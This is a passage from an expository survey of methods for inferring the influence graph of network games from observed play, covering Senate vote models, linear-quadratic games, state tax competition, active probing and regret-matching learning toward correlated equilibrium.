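Honorio and Ortiz tested their methods on games they had designed. They measured how close the learned distribution over profiles was to the true one and how many equilibria the learned game missed or wrongly added, but these measures don't test whether the learned graph had the right edges. For comparison, they fitted Ising models, which are Markov random fields for variables with two values.

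One game had four players and four equilibria, and another had nine players and 16 equilibria. For each, they drew 50 observations to fit the models, with q set to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and repeated this 50 times. In both games, the regressions and related methods came closer to the truth than the Ising models. In the smaller game, these methods also beat an exhaustive search for the highest likelihood, which overfitted. With q = 0.9, every method recovered the equilibria of the smaller game perfectly.

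In random games with 20 players and between 10 and 300 observations, their methods again did better than the Ising models, especially when the true game had fewer than 20 equilibria. The exception was a set of dense games with only negative weights, which averaged more than 1,000 equilibria. Dense games with only positive weights were also difficult. They usually had just the two unanimous equilibria, as in the three-player example. A slower method that kept f in the score did better on them, but it is practical only for up to about 15 players.

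All these data came from the model that the methods assume. In a separate test with four players, Honorio and Ortiz mixed observations from a game with observations from an Ising model. Each model fitted better than the other when all the data came from it.

### Votes in the US Senate

Honorio and Ortiz then used Senate votes from three sessions: 613 votes from 1995, 380 from 2001 and 215 from 2008. They counted abstentions as votes against, and first sampled 20 senators so that they could calculate likelihoods. The learned games had a higher likelihood than Ising models on votes not used for fitting.

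They also fitted games to all 100 senators for the Congresses from 1989 to 2010. In these games, influence was stronger within parties than between them, and influence between parties declined over time. The games generally had between 100,000 and a million equilibria, out of about 10^30 possible profiles. Each session has only a few hundred votes, so almost none of these equilibria appear in the data. The rest follow from the assumption that influence is linear.

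Irfan and Ortiz used such games to look for a small group of senators whose votes leave only one possible choice for everyone else. The group they found closely resembled the "Gang of Six", the senators who negotiated over the debt ceiling in 2011.

The individual edges are harder to interpret. In the graph for the Congress of 2007–2009, Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton, John McCain and Barack Obama have very few outgoing edges, and Obama's only one leads to Russ Feingold. Honorio and Ortiz suggest that these senators were busy running for president and that their influence passed through other prominent members of their parties. Missed votes may also explain the pattern, since candidates miss many votes and the data record each one as a no. The results also vary between analyses, as Clinton was among the five senators with the most direct influence in a separate analysis of the 2008 session.

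More generally, the model treats every bill as the same game, with the same weights and thresholds. A senator's own preferences can't vary from bill to bill, so when two senators vote alike on a wide range of bills, the inferred graph tends to show influence between them, even if they never spoke and only judged each bill by the same principles. Honorio and Ortiz propose letting influences and thresholds depend on the topic of the bill, but leave this to future work.

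They warn that their graph does not identify the true direct influences and that no model could be expected to capture them faithfully. Checking individual edges would require controlled experiments designed with experts on the Senate.

### How much data the equilibria need

Since the edges cannot be recovered, most of the theory concerns how many observations are needed to recover the set of pure equilibria. Honorio and Ortiz prove a weaker guarantee, that the fitted game's likelihood approaches the best achievable by any linear influence game. This requires on the order of n³ observations for n players, or a million roll-call votes for 100 senators, ignoring constant factors.

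*On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games* (Honorio, 2016) covers polymatrix games with any fixed number of actions. Its method searches every game with at most d neighbours per player for the one with the highest likelihood, which is impractical. If the noise follows the mixture model and the true game has at least two equilibria, about d·n·log² n observations are enough when d is small, and about n²·log n when d grows with n. The method needs no assumption about the size of the payoffs.

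With that much data, the learned game has all the true equilibria, but it may also have false ones. Honorio notes that excluding the false ones takes about n² times as many observations. The formula also leaves out a factor that grows with the square of E/q. It matters because each equilibrium appears with probability q/E, and a sample that lacks an equilibrium gives little evidence that it exists. For a game with 100,000 equilibria, the factor is more than ten billion.

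Regression seems to need far less data. Ghoshal and Honorio (2016), in *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games*, analysed the separate logistic regressions for linear influence games and concluded that the number of observations needed grows only as a power of d times the logarithm of n. They assume the mixture model and a strictly positive payoff for every player at every equilibrium. A player with zero payoff is indifferent, so the smallest error in the estimated weights could make the payoff negative and remove the equilibrium. The chain and the star fail the payoff condition because player 1 is always indifferent. In simulations, the method recovered the equilibria exactly for large classes of games.

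*Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) extended the analysis to any noise that gives every profile some probability and makes each equilibrium more likely than any non-equilibrium profile. Some noise helps, because if the data contained only the two unanimous profiles, the senators would all agree on every vote, and a regression couldn't separate one colleague's effect from another's.

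Their theorem gives a rate of d⁴·log n when q is a fixed constant, and d²·log n when q is at most a constant multiple of f, the share of profiles that are equilibria. The second rate can't hold in general. In a game with 30 players and one equilibrium, f is about one in a billion, so the equilibrium would appear only a few times in a billion observations. A few hundred observations would almost certainly not include it, so no method could find it.

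An error in the proof explains this. One step assumes that at any profile that is not an equilibrium, every player would do at least as well by switching. But a profile fails to be an equilibrium if even one player would gain by switching, and the others may be strictly better off staying put. The final step also shows only that the learned game keeps the true equilibria, not that it has no others. The proof therefore doesn't establish either rate, although the method may still work well in practice.

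The same paper argues that any method needs at least about d·log n observations, because the data must distinguish among the many possible sets of influential players.

*Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) adapts the regression to polymatrix games with m actions. Each possible neighbour now contributes a table of payoffs instead of a single weight, and the penalty is designed to remove whole tables at once. With about m⁴·d⁴·log(nd) observations, every equilibrium of the learned game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the true one. This requires each equilibrium to be more likely than any non-equilibrium profile, but places no restriction on the payoffs. Recovering exactly the same equilibria requires a larger gap between the payoffs of different actions. The learned graph doesn't have to resemble the true one, because games on different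 graphs can have the same equilibria.

### Assuming that the graph is a tree

Garg and Jaakkola (2016), in *Learning Tree Structured Potential Games*, restrict the graph to a tree. In a potential game, a single function of the profile, called the potential, rises whenever a player gains by switching alone. A profile is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it is a local maximum of the potential, meaning that no single player's switch would raise it. They look for a potential built from the edges of a tree that makes the observed profiles local maxima, with as wide a margin as possible over the profiles one switch away. They prove that this is NP-hard even for trees, and use an approximate method that breaks the problem into easier parts.

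The evidence comes from experiments on synthetic data and real decisions, including votes. Ghoshal and Honorio report that a tree they learned from US Supreme Court data matched the justices' known ideologies. This is weak evidence of influence, because justices with similar views would vote alike even if they ignored one another.

Knowing that the graph is a tree does not determine the edges either. Three players can form three trees, one for each choice of the player in the middle. If every player wants to match their neighbours, the two outer players copy the middle one, so the only equilibria are the two unanimous profiles, whoever is in the middle.

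## Inferring the graph when actions are continuous

A yes-or-no vote shows which way a senator's incentives pointed, but not how strongly. A continuous action, such as hours of study or a tax rate, is more informative, because a small change in one player's action can cause a small, measurable change in another's. An analyst who observes enough of these changes can recover the graph, but only by assuming something about why players' choices differ.

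### Linear-quadratic games

In a linear-quadratic network game, each player i chooses a number x_i, such as a level of effort, and gets the payoff

α_i·x_i − ½·x_i² + sum over j of g_ij·x_i·x_j.

Here α_i is player i's own motive, the benefit of each unit of effort when nobody else makes any. The second term is the cost of effort, which rises faster the more effort the player makes. The influence weight g_ij is how much each unit of j's effort adds to the benefit of each unit of i's effort. A positive weight gives i a reason to do more when j does more, and a negative one gives i a reason to do less. Nobody influences themselves, so g_ii is zero, and the dependency graph has an edge from j to i exactly when g_ij is not zero.

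An extra unit of effort changes i's payoff at the rate α_i − x_i + (sum over j of g_ij·x_j). The payoff is highest where this rate is zero, so the best response is

x_i = α_i + sum over j of g_ij·x_j.

In equilibrium this holds for every player at once. Let x and α be the lists of all actions and motives, G the matrix with g_ij in row i and column j, and I the identity matrix. Then x = α + Gx, or

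(I − G)x = α.

Golub (2026) explains in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that the game has exactly one equilibrium if the spectral radius of G is below 1. An eigenvalue of G is a factor by which G scales some pattern of actions without changing its shape, and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. For two players who influence each other with weight w, the spectral radius is the absolute value of w. If w were above 1, each player would respond to an extra unit of the other's effort with more than one unit of their own, and their efforts would grow without limit.

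The equilibrium can also be written as x = α + Gα + G²α + …, where the first term is the players' own motives, the second is direct influence, and the third is influence through one intermediary. The later terms shrink toward zero, as in the games where influence fades with distance. If every motive is 1, x_i is player i's Katz–Bonacich centrality, a measure of network position that adds up all the routes by which influence reaches a player, giving long routes less weight. Golub describes uses of the model in studies of pupils' effort, criminal networks and industrial research. A government has to know G to work out which player's motive to raise for the largest increase in total effort.

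### Every graph fits a single equilibrium

Suppose two players both choose 2. At least three games explain this.

| Influence | Motives | Equilibrium | Equilibrium if player 1's motive rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each influences the other with weight ½ | 1 and 1 | 2, 2 | 3⅓, 2⅔ |
| Only player 1 influences player 2, with weight 1 | 2 and 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| None | 2 and 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |

With any number of players n and any matrix of influence weights G, setting the players' motives α equal to (I − G)x makes the observed actions x an equilibrium. These games differ only in how actions respond when something changes. One equilibrium gives n equations, but there are n(n − 1) unknown weights and n unknown motives.

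Observing the same game again doesn't help, because it has only one equilibrium. Observing it after the motives have changed adds n equations but also n unknown motives, so more equilibria help only if the analyst knows something about the motives. This differs from the games with two actions, where several graphs had exactly the same pure equilibria and the noise model did not help distinguish them.

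Even then, effects on payoffs that don't affect choices, like that of the shopping malls, leave no trace in x.

### Many equilibria with random motives

*Learning Quadratic Games on Networks* (Leng, Dong and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the same players play many games on one fixed network, with new motives in each game. In the simplest version, every motive is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, so any relationship between the players' actions must come from the network. The paper also assumes that influence is mutual (g_ij = g_ji) and that all the weights have the same sign.

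Under these assumptions, the covariance matrix of the players' actions is proportional to (I − G)^−2. If the spectral radius of G is below 1, only one symmetric G with zeros on its diagonal fits this matrix, so unlimited data would determine the graph. For two players who influence each other with weight ½, the correlation between their actions is 0.8.

The inferred graph depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose only one of the two players influences the other, with weight 0.8, and the leader's motive has variance 2.22 and the follower's 0.8. The actions then have exactly the same distribution as with mutual influence of ½ and motives of variance 1. Either player could be the leader, so an analyst who allowed one-way influence and unequal variances could not tell these three graphs apart.

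The algorithm looks for the network and the motives that together bring the observed actions closest to equilibrium, with penalties on large weights and large motives. The total weight is fixed, so the analyst must supply a number β that sets the strength and sign of influence. A second version assumes that linked players tend to have similar motives.

Leng and colleagues tested both versions on random networks of 20 players with 50 games each. Both generally found the links better than two standard methods, simple correlation and the graphical Lasso, which looks for pairs of players whose actions remain related after accounting for everyone else. Stronger influence made the links easier to find, because weak influence leaves the actions almost independent of the network. Links were harder to find in dense networks, probably because the effects of different neighbours mix together.

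The tests also used two real data sets. In the first, the actions were the choices of 182 households in an Indian village about rooms, beds and other facilities, and the benchmark was a survey of friendships. In the second, the actions were 235 countries' imports and exports in 2008, and the benchmark was the trade between them in 2002. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

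| | Correlation | Graphical Lasso | Independent motives | Similar motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village friendships | 0.525 | 0.564 | 0.575 | 0.576 |
| World trade | 0.523 | 0.570 | 0.622 | 0.677 |

The village scores are barely better than guessing. This may be due as much to the benchmark as to the method, since a list of friends is not a dependency graph. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the settings, including β, that performed best, and an analyst without a benchmark couldn't identify those settings.

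From the results of 37 Swiss referendums, the method produced groups of cantons that roughly matched the French-speaking areas, the German-speaking areas and five of the most conservative cantons. This is weak evidence of influence, for the same reason as with the Supreme Court justices.

### Panel data with observed motives

Instead of assuming that motives are random, an analyst can measure something that changes them. De Paula, Rasul and Souza (2023), in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, use records that follow the same players over many periods and include a characteristic z_i of each player, such as a state's unemployment rate. Their model is

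x_i = ρ·(sum over j of W_ij·x_j) + b·z_i + c·(sum over j of W_ij·z_j) + unobserved shocks.

W holds the relative weights and ρ is the overall strength of influence, so G = ρW. The other terms make up the motive, which can depend on the neighbours' characteristics as well as the player's own.

A change in one player's characteristic now does what raising player 1's motive did in the two-player example. Regressing every action on every characteristic shows how much each player's action responds to each player's characteristic, directly or through other players. The remaining task is to separate the direct effects from the indirect ones.

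They illustrate this with three people. When person 1's characteristic rises by 1, person 1's action rises by 0.604 and person 2's by 0.681. The same holds with persons 1 and 2 swapped. Person 3 responds only to their own characteristic, by 0.4, and affects nobody, so person 3 is isolated and the direct effect of one's own characteristic is b = 0.4. Persons 1 and 2 influence each other, and we can set the weight between them to 1. Person 1's response to their own characteristic is the direct effect plus ρ times person 2's response, so 0.604 = 0.4 + 0.681ρ, which gives ρ = 0.3. Person 2's response to person 1's characteristic is a direct effect c plus ρ times person 1's response, so 0.681 = c + 0.604ρ, which gives c = 0.5. Without person 3, there would be only two equations for the three unknowns.

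The general result needs the following assumptions.

- Nobody influences themselves.
- Influence dies out as it spreads. For every player, the absolute values of the weights in G add up to less than 1.
- The two kinds of influence don't cancel out, so ρb + c is not zero.
- At least one player's weights in W add up to a known number. Otherwise, doubling W while halving ρ and c would change nothing.
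- Players differ in how much influence returns to them in two steps. In a network where all links are equally strong, this means that some have more mutual links than others.
- The network stays the same throughout.
- The characteristics are unrelated to the unobserved shocks, or the analyst has other variables that can stand in for them.

At most two networks then fit the data, and only one does if ρ is positive and no weight is negative. This result doesn't require the network to be sparse, but in practice estimation does, because the number of possible links quickly approaches the number of observations. For 48 states over 53 years, there are 2,256 possible links and 2,544 observations. De Paula and colleagues therefore use a penalty that shrinks weak links to zero.

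In simulations on networks of 30 to 70 people, the method left out more than 95% of the absent links even with only five periods. With 25 periods, it found at least 85% of the strong links but missed many weak ones. In a high-school friendship network, it recovered only 30% of all links. Shocks common to all players can be removed only if each player's weights add up to 1, so the method imposes this. As a result, when it drops a weak link, it makes that player's remaining links look stronger than they are. In the high-school network, it reported 113 strong links when there were 61.

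### Tax competition between US states

A state that raises taxes may lose residents or businesses to other states, and voters may judge their governor by comparing their taxes with those in other states. Studies of tax competition usually assume that states respond to the states they border. De Paula and colleagues instead estimated the network from tax changes in the 48 mainland states between 1962 and 2015, using each state's income, unemployment and shares of young and elderly people as characteristics.

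The map of borders has 214 links, counting each direction separately. The estimated network has 49, and only nine of these are between states that share a border. A state raises its tax by about 45 cents when the taxes of the states that influence it rise by an average of a dollar. Only 12% of the estimated links run both ways. Twenty states influence no other state, while Alabama influences five, Pennsylvania and Montana influence four each, and South Carolina also influences four (Georgia, Missouri, Montana and Virginia).

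A separate regression compared the estimated links with the borders that the method had rejected as links. Distance strongly predicted which group a pair of states belonged to, but this is expected because every rejected pair shares a border and 40 of the 49 estimated links join states that don't. Links were less likely between states whose governors usually belonged to the same party. States known as tax havens had less influence on others, although Montana, a listed tax haven, was one of the most influential states.

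The method was tested on simulated data in which the true network was the map of borders. It found 89% of the strong links and 72% of the weak ones and added no false ones. If border links had governed tax setting, the method would probably have found most of them in the real data, so its failure to do so is good evidence against the usual assumption that they do.

The evidence for the particular links is weaker. Since each state's weights add up to 1, each must respond to at least one other state. With 49 links for 48 states, 47 states respond to exactly one other and the remaining state responds to two. The real pattern is unlikely to be so simple, and the simulations suggest that the method may have dropped weaker links and added their weight to the strongest. Allowing the network to change gradually gave a denser network in later years, and the response to a dollar rose from about 35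 to 50 cents.

### Payoffs of unknown shape

The methods above assume that best responses are linear. Barik and Honorio (2020), in *Provable Sample Complexity Guarantees for Learning of Continuous-Action Graphical Games*, allow payoffs of almost any shape, but their method needs noisy observations of payoffs as well as actions. Each player's payoff must be a sum of functions, one for each neighbour, that depend on the player's own action and that neighbour's. The method approximates each function by a weighted sum of r standard curves, such as sines and cosines, and uses a version of the Lasso to find which weights are not zero. A player's neighbours are those whose curves receive non-zero weights.

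Sparsity makes this possible with few observations. If each player has at most d neighbours, the number needed grows in proportion to d³ log n, for a fixed number of curves. The theorem also requires that the neighbours' curves vary enough to separate their effects, that the other players' curves aren't too easy to predict from the neighbours', and that the true weights aren't too close to zero.

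The first of these conditions is a serious restriction if the data contain only equilibria. A linear-quadratic game with fixed payoffs and a spectral radius below 1 has one equilibrium, so all the observations would be the same. Observing payoffs wouldn't help either, because substituting the best response into the payoff formula gives player i ½·x_i² in equilibrium, whatever the influence weights are. The data must therefore come from games with many equilibria or include play away from equilibrium.

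Barik and Honorio applied the method to potato growing in 31 European countries from 1973 to 2019, treating each country's production as its action and its potato price as its payoff. The method identified many central and southern European countries, along with Iceland and Portugal, as influential. There is no known network to compare this with, and the method estimates 480 weights for each country from only 47 yearly observations. Price is also only part of what a country gains from growing potatoes.

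### Perturbing play that has settled down

If neither motives nor measured characteristics change, the players soon stop changing their actions too. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Strategic Interactions in Network Games Under Decaying Active Probing*, study linear-quadratic games in which each player repeatedly best responds to what the others did in the previous round:

x(t+1) = α + G·x(t).

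If the spectral radius of G is below 1, the actions approach the equilibrium from any starting point. Suppose four players with motives of 1 all start at 0, and the weights on each player add up to ½. All four then choose 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Their actions are the same whether each responds to one other player with weight ½ or to all three with weight 1/6. After 20 rounds, everyone is within two millionths of 2, so a tiny measurement error would hide any further movement.

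Their remedy is to perturb some of the players' choices at random and watch how the effects spread.

1. Choose the players to perturb. B is a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each of them and zeros everywhere else.
2. In round t, draw a random number for each of these players from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and divide it by t^κ, where κ is a small positive number. Call the list of results u(t).
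3. Add the perturbations to the players' choices, so that x(t+1) = α + G·x(t) + B·u(t), and record everyone's actions.
4. Subtract each round from the next. The motives are constant, so they drop out, leaving changes that depend only on G, the previous changes and the perturbations.
5. Use regression to find the G that explains these changes.

### The rank condition

Their first theorem says when some combination of starting actions and perturbations can reveal G. This is possible exactly when

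rank [λI − G, α, B] ≥ n − 1 for every complex number λ.

The brackets mean that the three blocks are side by side in one matrix, and the rank is its number of linearly independent columns. The rank needs checking only when λ is an eigenvalue of G, because for any other λ the first block already has rank n.

Each eigenvalue λ has at least one corresponding weighted sum of the players' actions. Each round multiplies this sum by λ and adds any contribution from the motives and perturbations. If neither contributes, the sum depends only on λ and the starting actions. The condition allows at most one such sum for each eigenvalue, because two independent ones would shrink by the same factor every round and stay in a fixed ratio, so the data could not separate them.

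In the example with four players who all respond to one another with weight 1/6, every difference between two players' actions is a sum of this kind, with λ = −1/6. Three of these differences are independent, and equal motives don't affect any of them, so the analyst has to perturb at least two players. If the four players instead stand in a ring and each responds to the next with weight ½, the eigenvalues all differ and suitable starting actions are enough. The theorem treats all n² entries of G as unknown, so an analyst who uses the fact that nobody influences themselves can sometimes need fewer perturbations.

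The remaining theorems about recovering G need a stronger condition, controllability, which requires [λI − G, B] to have rank n for every λ. This means the perturbations can reach every pattern of actions, directly or by spreading through the network. Perturbing one player is enough for the ring, but the group of four requires perturbing three. Controllability always fails if a player whom nobody influences is not perturbed, because that player's action never changes and no one can measure how others respond to it.

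Unfortunately, the analyst needs G to check either condition. The only choice that is certain to work is to perturb everyone.

### What the theorems guarantee

If the spectral radius is below 1, controllability holds and κ is at most 1/(2(n + 1)), then with probability 1 the regression recovers G exactly after a finite number of rounds. Play still converges to the original equilibrium because the perturbations fade away.

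The perturbations fade very slowly, however. With six players, κ can be at most 1/14, so they take at least 10^14 rounds to shrink to a tenth of their original size. The upper limit on κ falls as the number of players grows. In practice, an analyst with noiseless data could stop once the regression had a unique solution.

If the players' choices also contain random errors, exact recovery is generally impossible. Xin and colleagues assume that these errors are bounded, average to zero and are independent from round to round, and require κ to be below 1/(6(n + 2)). They first estimate G by ordinary regression, then run a Lasso that penalises a weight more heavily if its first estimate was small. The estimates converge to the true weights, and after a finite number of rounds the method identifies exactly the right set of links. The players' actions keep fluctuating, but their average over time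 converges to the equilibrium.

If each player's choice has its own independent error in every round, the errors spread through the network, and a long enough record would reveal G without any deliberate perturbation. Perturbing requires far fewer rounds because its effects are much larger than the errors.

The simulations used six players and 11 links with weights between −0.15 and 0.18. Without errors, the method eventually identified every link correctly. With errors of standard deviation 0.03, ordinary regression reported 27 of the 30 possible links, counting any weight larger than 0.001, while the Lasso reported exactly the 11 true ones. The 0.001 cut-off makes ordinary regression look worse than necessary, since the weakest true link was 0.09. The simulations also perturbed all six players, so they don't test how well the method works when some players can't be perturbed.

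### Who could do this

The method suits someone who can change individual players' incentives and see everyone's choices in every round. Xin and colleagues give the example of a company that pays households to adjust their electricity use when supply is tight. A household's action is the change from its normal consumption. Households may influence one another by example, by sharing information or through the local grid, and the company rarely knows who influences whom. It could offer short-term rebates or discounts to selected households, or control some of their appliances directly, and then watch whose consumption changes in later rounds.

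Direct control of appliances suits the method better than rebates do. The version that allows for errors subtracts the perturbation from each household's response, so the company has to know how much it changed consumption. It can set a water heater precisely but can only estimate the effect of a rebate. The company also has to distinguish influence between households from outside causes such as weather. If a hot afternoon makes a whole street turn on its air conditioning, neighbours may seem to be responding to each other when they are all responding to the heat. Hot days also tend to follow one another, so the errors are no longer independent from round to round.

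## Learning to play without knowing the graph

Outside analysts struggle to recover the graph, but the players may not need it. If they play the same game many times, each player can compare what their actions earned with what other actions would have earned. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* showed that a simple rule based on this comparison leads play to correlated equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and actions, whatever its graph.

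### Regret matching

Regret has so far meant what a player could gain by switching away from a given set of strategies, but here it is measured over past rounds. A player's regret for choosing action j rather than k is how much higher their average payoff would have been if they had chosen k whenever they chose j, while everyone else acted as before. If the payoff would have been lower, the regret is zero. Swap regret combines these comparisons by letting the player pick the best replacement for each action.

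The rule, called regret matching, works as follows.

1. Choose any action in the first round.
2. After each round, take the action j just played and calculate the regret for not having played each other action k instead.
3. Switch to k with probability equal to that regret divided by a constant μ, and otherwise repeat j. The constant must be large enough that there is always some chance of repeating j.

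In the chain A–B–C from the section on trees, A and C each get 1 for matching B, while B gets 1 for differing from A and ½ for matching C. In this example, μ is 4 and everyone starts with their first action.

| Round | A | B | C | Payoffs of A, B, C | Chance of switching next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | First | 1, ½, 1 | B: 1/8 |
| 2 | First | First | First | 1, ½, 1 | B: 1/8 |
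| 3 | First | Second | First | 0, 1, 0 | None |
| 4 | First | Second | First | 0, 1, 0 | None |
| 5 | First | Second | First | 0, 1, 0 | A and C: 1/20 each |

In round 1, B would have got 1 from the second action instead of ½, so B's regret is ½ and B switches with probability 1/8. In this example B stays once and then switches. A and C now get 0 and would get 1 from their second action, but they don't switch right away, because in rounds 1 and 2 the second action would have lowered their payoff by 1. After round 5, three gains outweigh two losses. The average gain is 1/5, so each of them switches with probability 1/20.

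A's calculation would be exactly the same if B had fifty other neighbours or if A had never heard of C.

### Why small regrets give a correlated equilibrium

Let z(a) be the share of rounds in which the players chose profile a. Player i's average gain from replacing j with k is

sum over profiles a in which i plays j of z(a) · [u_i(k, a_−i) − u_i(a)].

A correlated equilibrium requires this sum, with the mediator's probabilities in place of z, to be at most zero for every player and every pair of actions. The record of play is therefore close to a correlated equilibrium exactly when all the regrets are small. Each condition involves only one player's payoffs, so the players can satisfy all of them without knowing who affects whom. The history they all observe coordinates their actions, as the mediator would.

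Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone uses regret matching, then with probability 1 the frequencies of the profiles converge to the set of correlated equilibria, though not necessarily to a single point in it. If the frequencies stayed inside the set from some round on, all regrets would be zero, nobody would switch again and the same profile would repeat forever. So either play settles on a pure Nash equilibrium or the frequencies keep leaving the set, by ever smaller amounts.

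The guarantee is about how often each profile of actions is played, not how often each player chooses each action. In the film game, if each partner tossed their own coin, they would choose each film as often as if they shared one. But the wife's expected payoff would be only 0.75, and she could raise it to 1 by always choosing the thriller.

Short-run behaviour can also look nothing like an equilibrium. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) simulates regret matching in Matching Pennies. The long-run frequencies converge, but averages over 200 rounds remain far from equilibrium for long stretches.

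A variant of the rule has a guarantee that holds whatever the other players do. The player treats the regrets as rates of switching between actions and plays the mixed strategy that this switching leaves unchanged, as in the direct computation of correlated equilibria. The expected gains from switching in the next round, weighted by the regrets, then add up to zero.

This limits how fast regret can build up. On average, each round raises the sum of the squares of the player's total regrets by at most the sum of the squares of that round's gains. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that increase is at most m − 1, because only the m − 1 replacements for the action just played can gain anything. After T rounds the sum is at most (m − 1)·T on average, so the expected regret per round for any replacement is at most √((m − 1)/T). With three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.014, however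 many players there are and however they are connected.

Play can converge faster if everyone uses a more elaborate rule that anticipates the next round's payoffs. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) gives such a rule. Under it, the distance from correlated equilibrium after T rounds is of order n^(3/2)·m^(5/2)·log T/T, multiplied by the range of the payoffs, which the players don't have to know in advance. The bound grows with the number of players but doesn't depend on the graph.

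Many learning rules limit only a weaker kind of regret, the gain a player would have made by playing one fixed action in every round. Suppose a commuter drives on half of all days and takes the bus on the other half. On driving days, the car is worth 1 and everything else 0. On bus days, the bus is worth ½, the train 1 and the car 0. The commuter averages ¾, which beats always driving (½), always taking the bus (¼) and always taking the train (½). But taking the train on every bus day would raise the average to 1. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that rules that remove only regret about fixed actions lead to coarse correlated equilibrium, a larger set that allows missed gains like this one. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often credit such rules with reaching correlated equilibrium. With only two actions, as in the chain, the two kinds of regret coincide.

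### What each player has to know

In the original version of regret matching, a player has to know their own payoff function, but not anyone else's, and see what everyone did. The player then keeps m(m − 1) running averages, which is six for an owner on the road choosing among three kinds of building.

Knowing one's own payoff function can require a lot of information. A player who doesn't know the graph needs a full payoff table, while one who knows their neighbours needs only a local table. Players therefore benefit from knowing their own part of the graph, but not from knowing the rest. A player who can see after each round the payoff each of their actions would have given doesn't need a table. For instance, a small investor can look up what other shares returned that day.

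*A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, also by Hart and Mas-Colell, considers players who know even less. They know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received, not their payoff functions or even how many others are playing. A modified rule uses the rounds in which a player chose an action to estimate the payoff it would have given in other rounds. The long-run frequencies of play still approach correlated equilibria.

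Learning rules that predict the other players' actions need more information. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the others will repeat their past frequencies of actions, and best responds. Players who don't know their payoffs must then learn one for every combination of all players' actions. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (Kara and Başar, 2025) reduces the number of payoffs to learn in games where a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action. With five players and three actions, each player learns 45 payoffs instead of 243. A player who knew that their payoff depended on only two of the others would need to learn 27.

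### Two games that no single set of rules can learn

Nash equilibrium is harder to learn, especially a fully mixed one, in which every player gives every action a positive probability. Each player is then indifferent between all their actions, and their equilibrium mix is special only because it keeps other players indifferent. A player who doesn't know the others' payoffs has no obvious way to find that mix.

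Learning rules that don't use the other players' payoffs, such as regret matching, are called uncoupled. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) studies uncoupled rules in which players continuously adjust their mixed strategies in response to the current expected payoff of each action. In a standard-order rule, the player's only memory is their current strategy. Earlier researchers had found a game with a single equilibrium that no standard-order rule can reach. In a higher-order rule, the player also tracks other quantities, such as a running average of past payoffs that helps predict how payoffs will change.

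Toonsi and Shamma prove that, for any fully mixed equilibrium that meets a mild regularity condition, some higher-order rule can use the extra memory to converge to it from nearby starting points. They also prove that no higher-order rule works for every game. Their proof uses two four-player games with the same four payoff matrices, in which each player's payoff depends on one other player. The games differ only in their graphs.

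| Player | Depends on, in the cycle | Depends on, in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

In a version with two actions, each player chooses heads or tails. Players 1, 2 and 3 get 1 for matching the player they depend on, and player 4 gets 1 for differing. In the cycle, the only equilibrium is for all four to toss fair coins. In the pairs, players 1 and 4 play Matching Pennies while 2 and 3 try to match each other. It is again an equilibrium for all four to toss fair coins, but there are also equilibria where 1 and 4 toss fair coins while 2 and 3 both always choose heads, or both always choose tails.

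Let w_i be player i's probability of playing heads minus ½, and suppose each player raises this probability at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of heads over tails.

| Rate of change of | Cycle | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 2w_2 | 2w_4 |
| w_2 | 2w_3 | 2w_3 |
| w_3 | 2w_4 | 2w_2 |
| w_4 | −2w_1 | −2w_1 |

Each column describes a 4 by 4 matrix that turns the current deviations into their rates of change. Small deviations die out exponentially only if all four eigenvalues have negative real parts, which makes their product, the determinant, positive. The determinant is 16 for the cycle and −16 for the pairs, so the fair coins are unstable in the pairs. They are also unstable in the cycle under this simple rule, but a rule with memory can stabilize them there.

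No amount of memory can make both games stable. Exchanging the columns for w_2 and w_4 turns one game's matrix into the other's, and exchanging two columns reverses the sign of the determinant. Memory adds the same rows and columns to both matrices, so the exchange still turns one into the other. Stability requires the determinant of a matrix of a given size to have one particular sign, so at most one of the two games can be stable, even if the four players all use different rules.

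The argument relies on the fact that, near the equilibrium, each player's rate of change doesn't depend on that player's own strategy. Toonsi and Shamma derive this by requiring that the rules also stay at rest at the mixed equilibrium of every game with slightly different payoffs. Suppose a small change in player 4's payoffs means that player 1 must choose heads with probability 0.51 to keep player 4 indifferent. Player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so a rule that pulled player 1 back towards ½ would move play away from the new equilibrium.

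The result also requires that the rules are smooth near the equilibrium, that the equilibrium is isolated and has players 2 and 4 using the same mix, and that all players have the same even number of actions. The number must be even because, with m actions, the proof exchanges m − 1 pairs of columns, which reverses the sign only if m is even. Toonsi and Shamma also give a four-action example in which a form of replicator dynamics that anticipates changes in payoffs reaches the mixed equilibrium in the cycle but not in the pairs.

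Whether a fixed set of rules finds a mixed Nash equilibrium can therefore depend on the graph, so anyone choosing the rules in advance needs to know something about it. However, the theorem covers only fully mixed equilibria, and one of the two games always has other equilibria. A standard result gives each equilibrium of a typical game a sign, and the signs add up to +1. The shared mixed equilibrium has opposite signs in the two games, so the game where its sign is −1 must have other equilibria. The theorem thus doesn't exclude a rule that succeeds whenever the equilibrium is unique. It also doesn't apply to correlated equilibrium, which regret matching approaches in both games.

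### Teams with a shared reward

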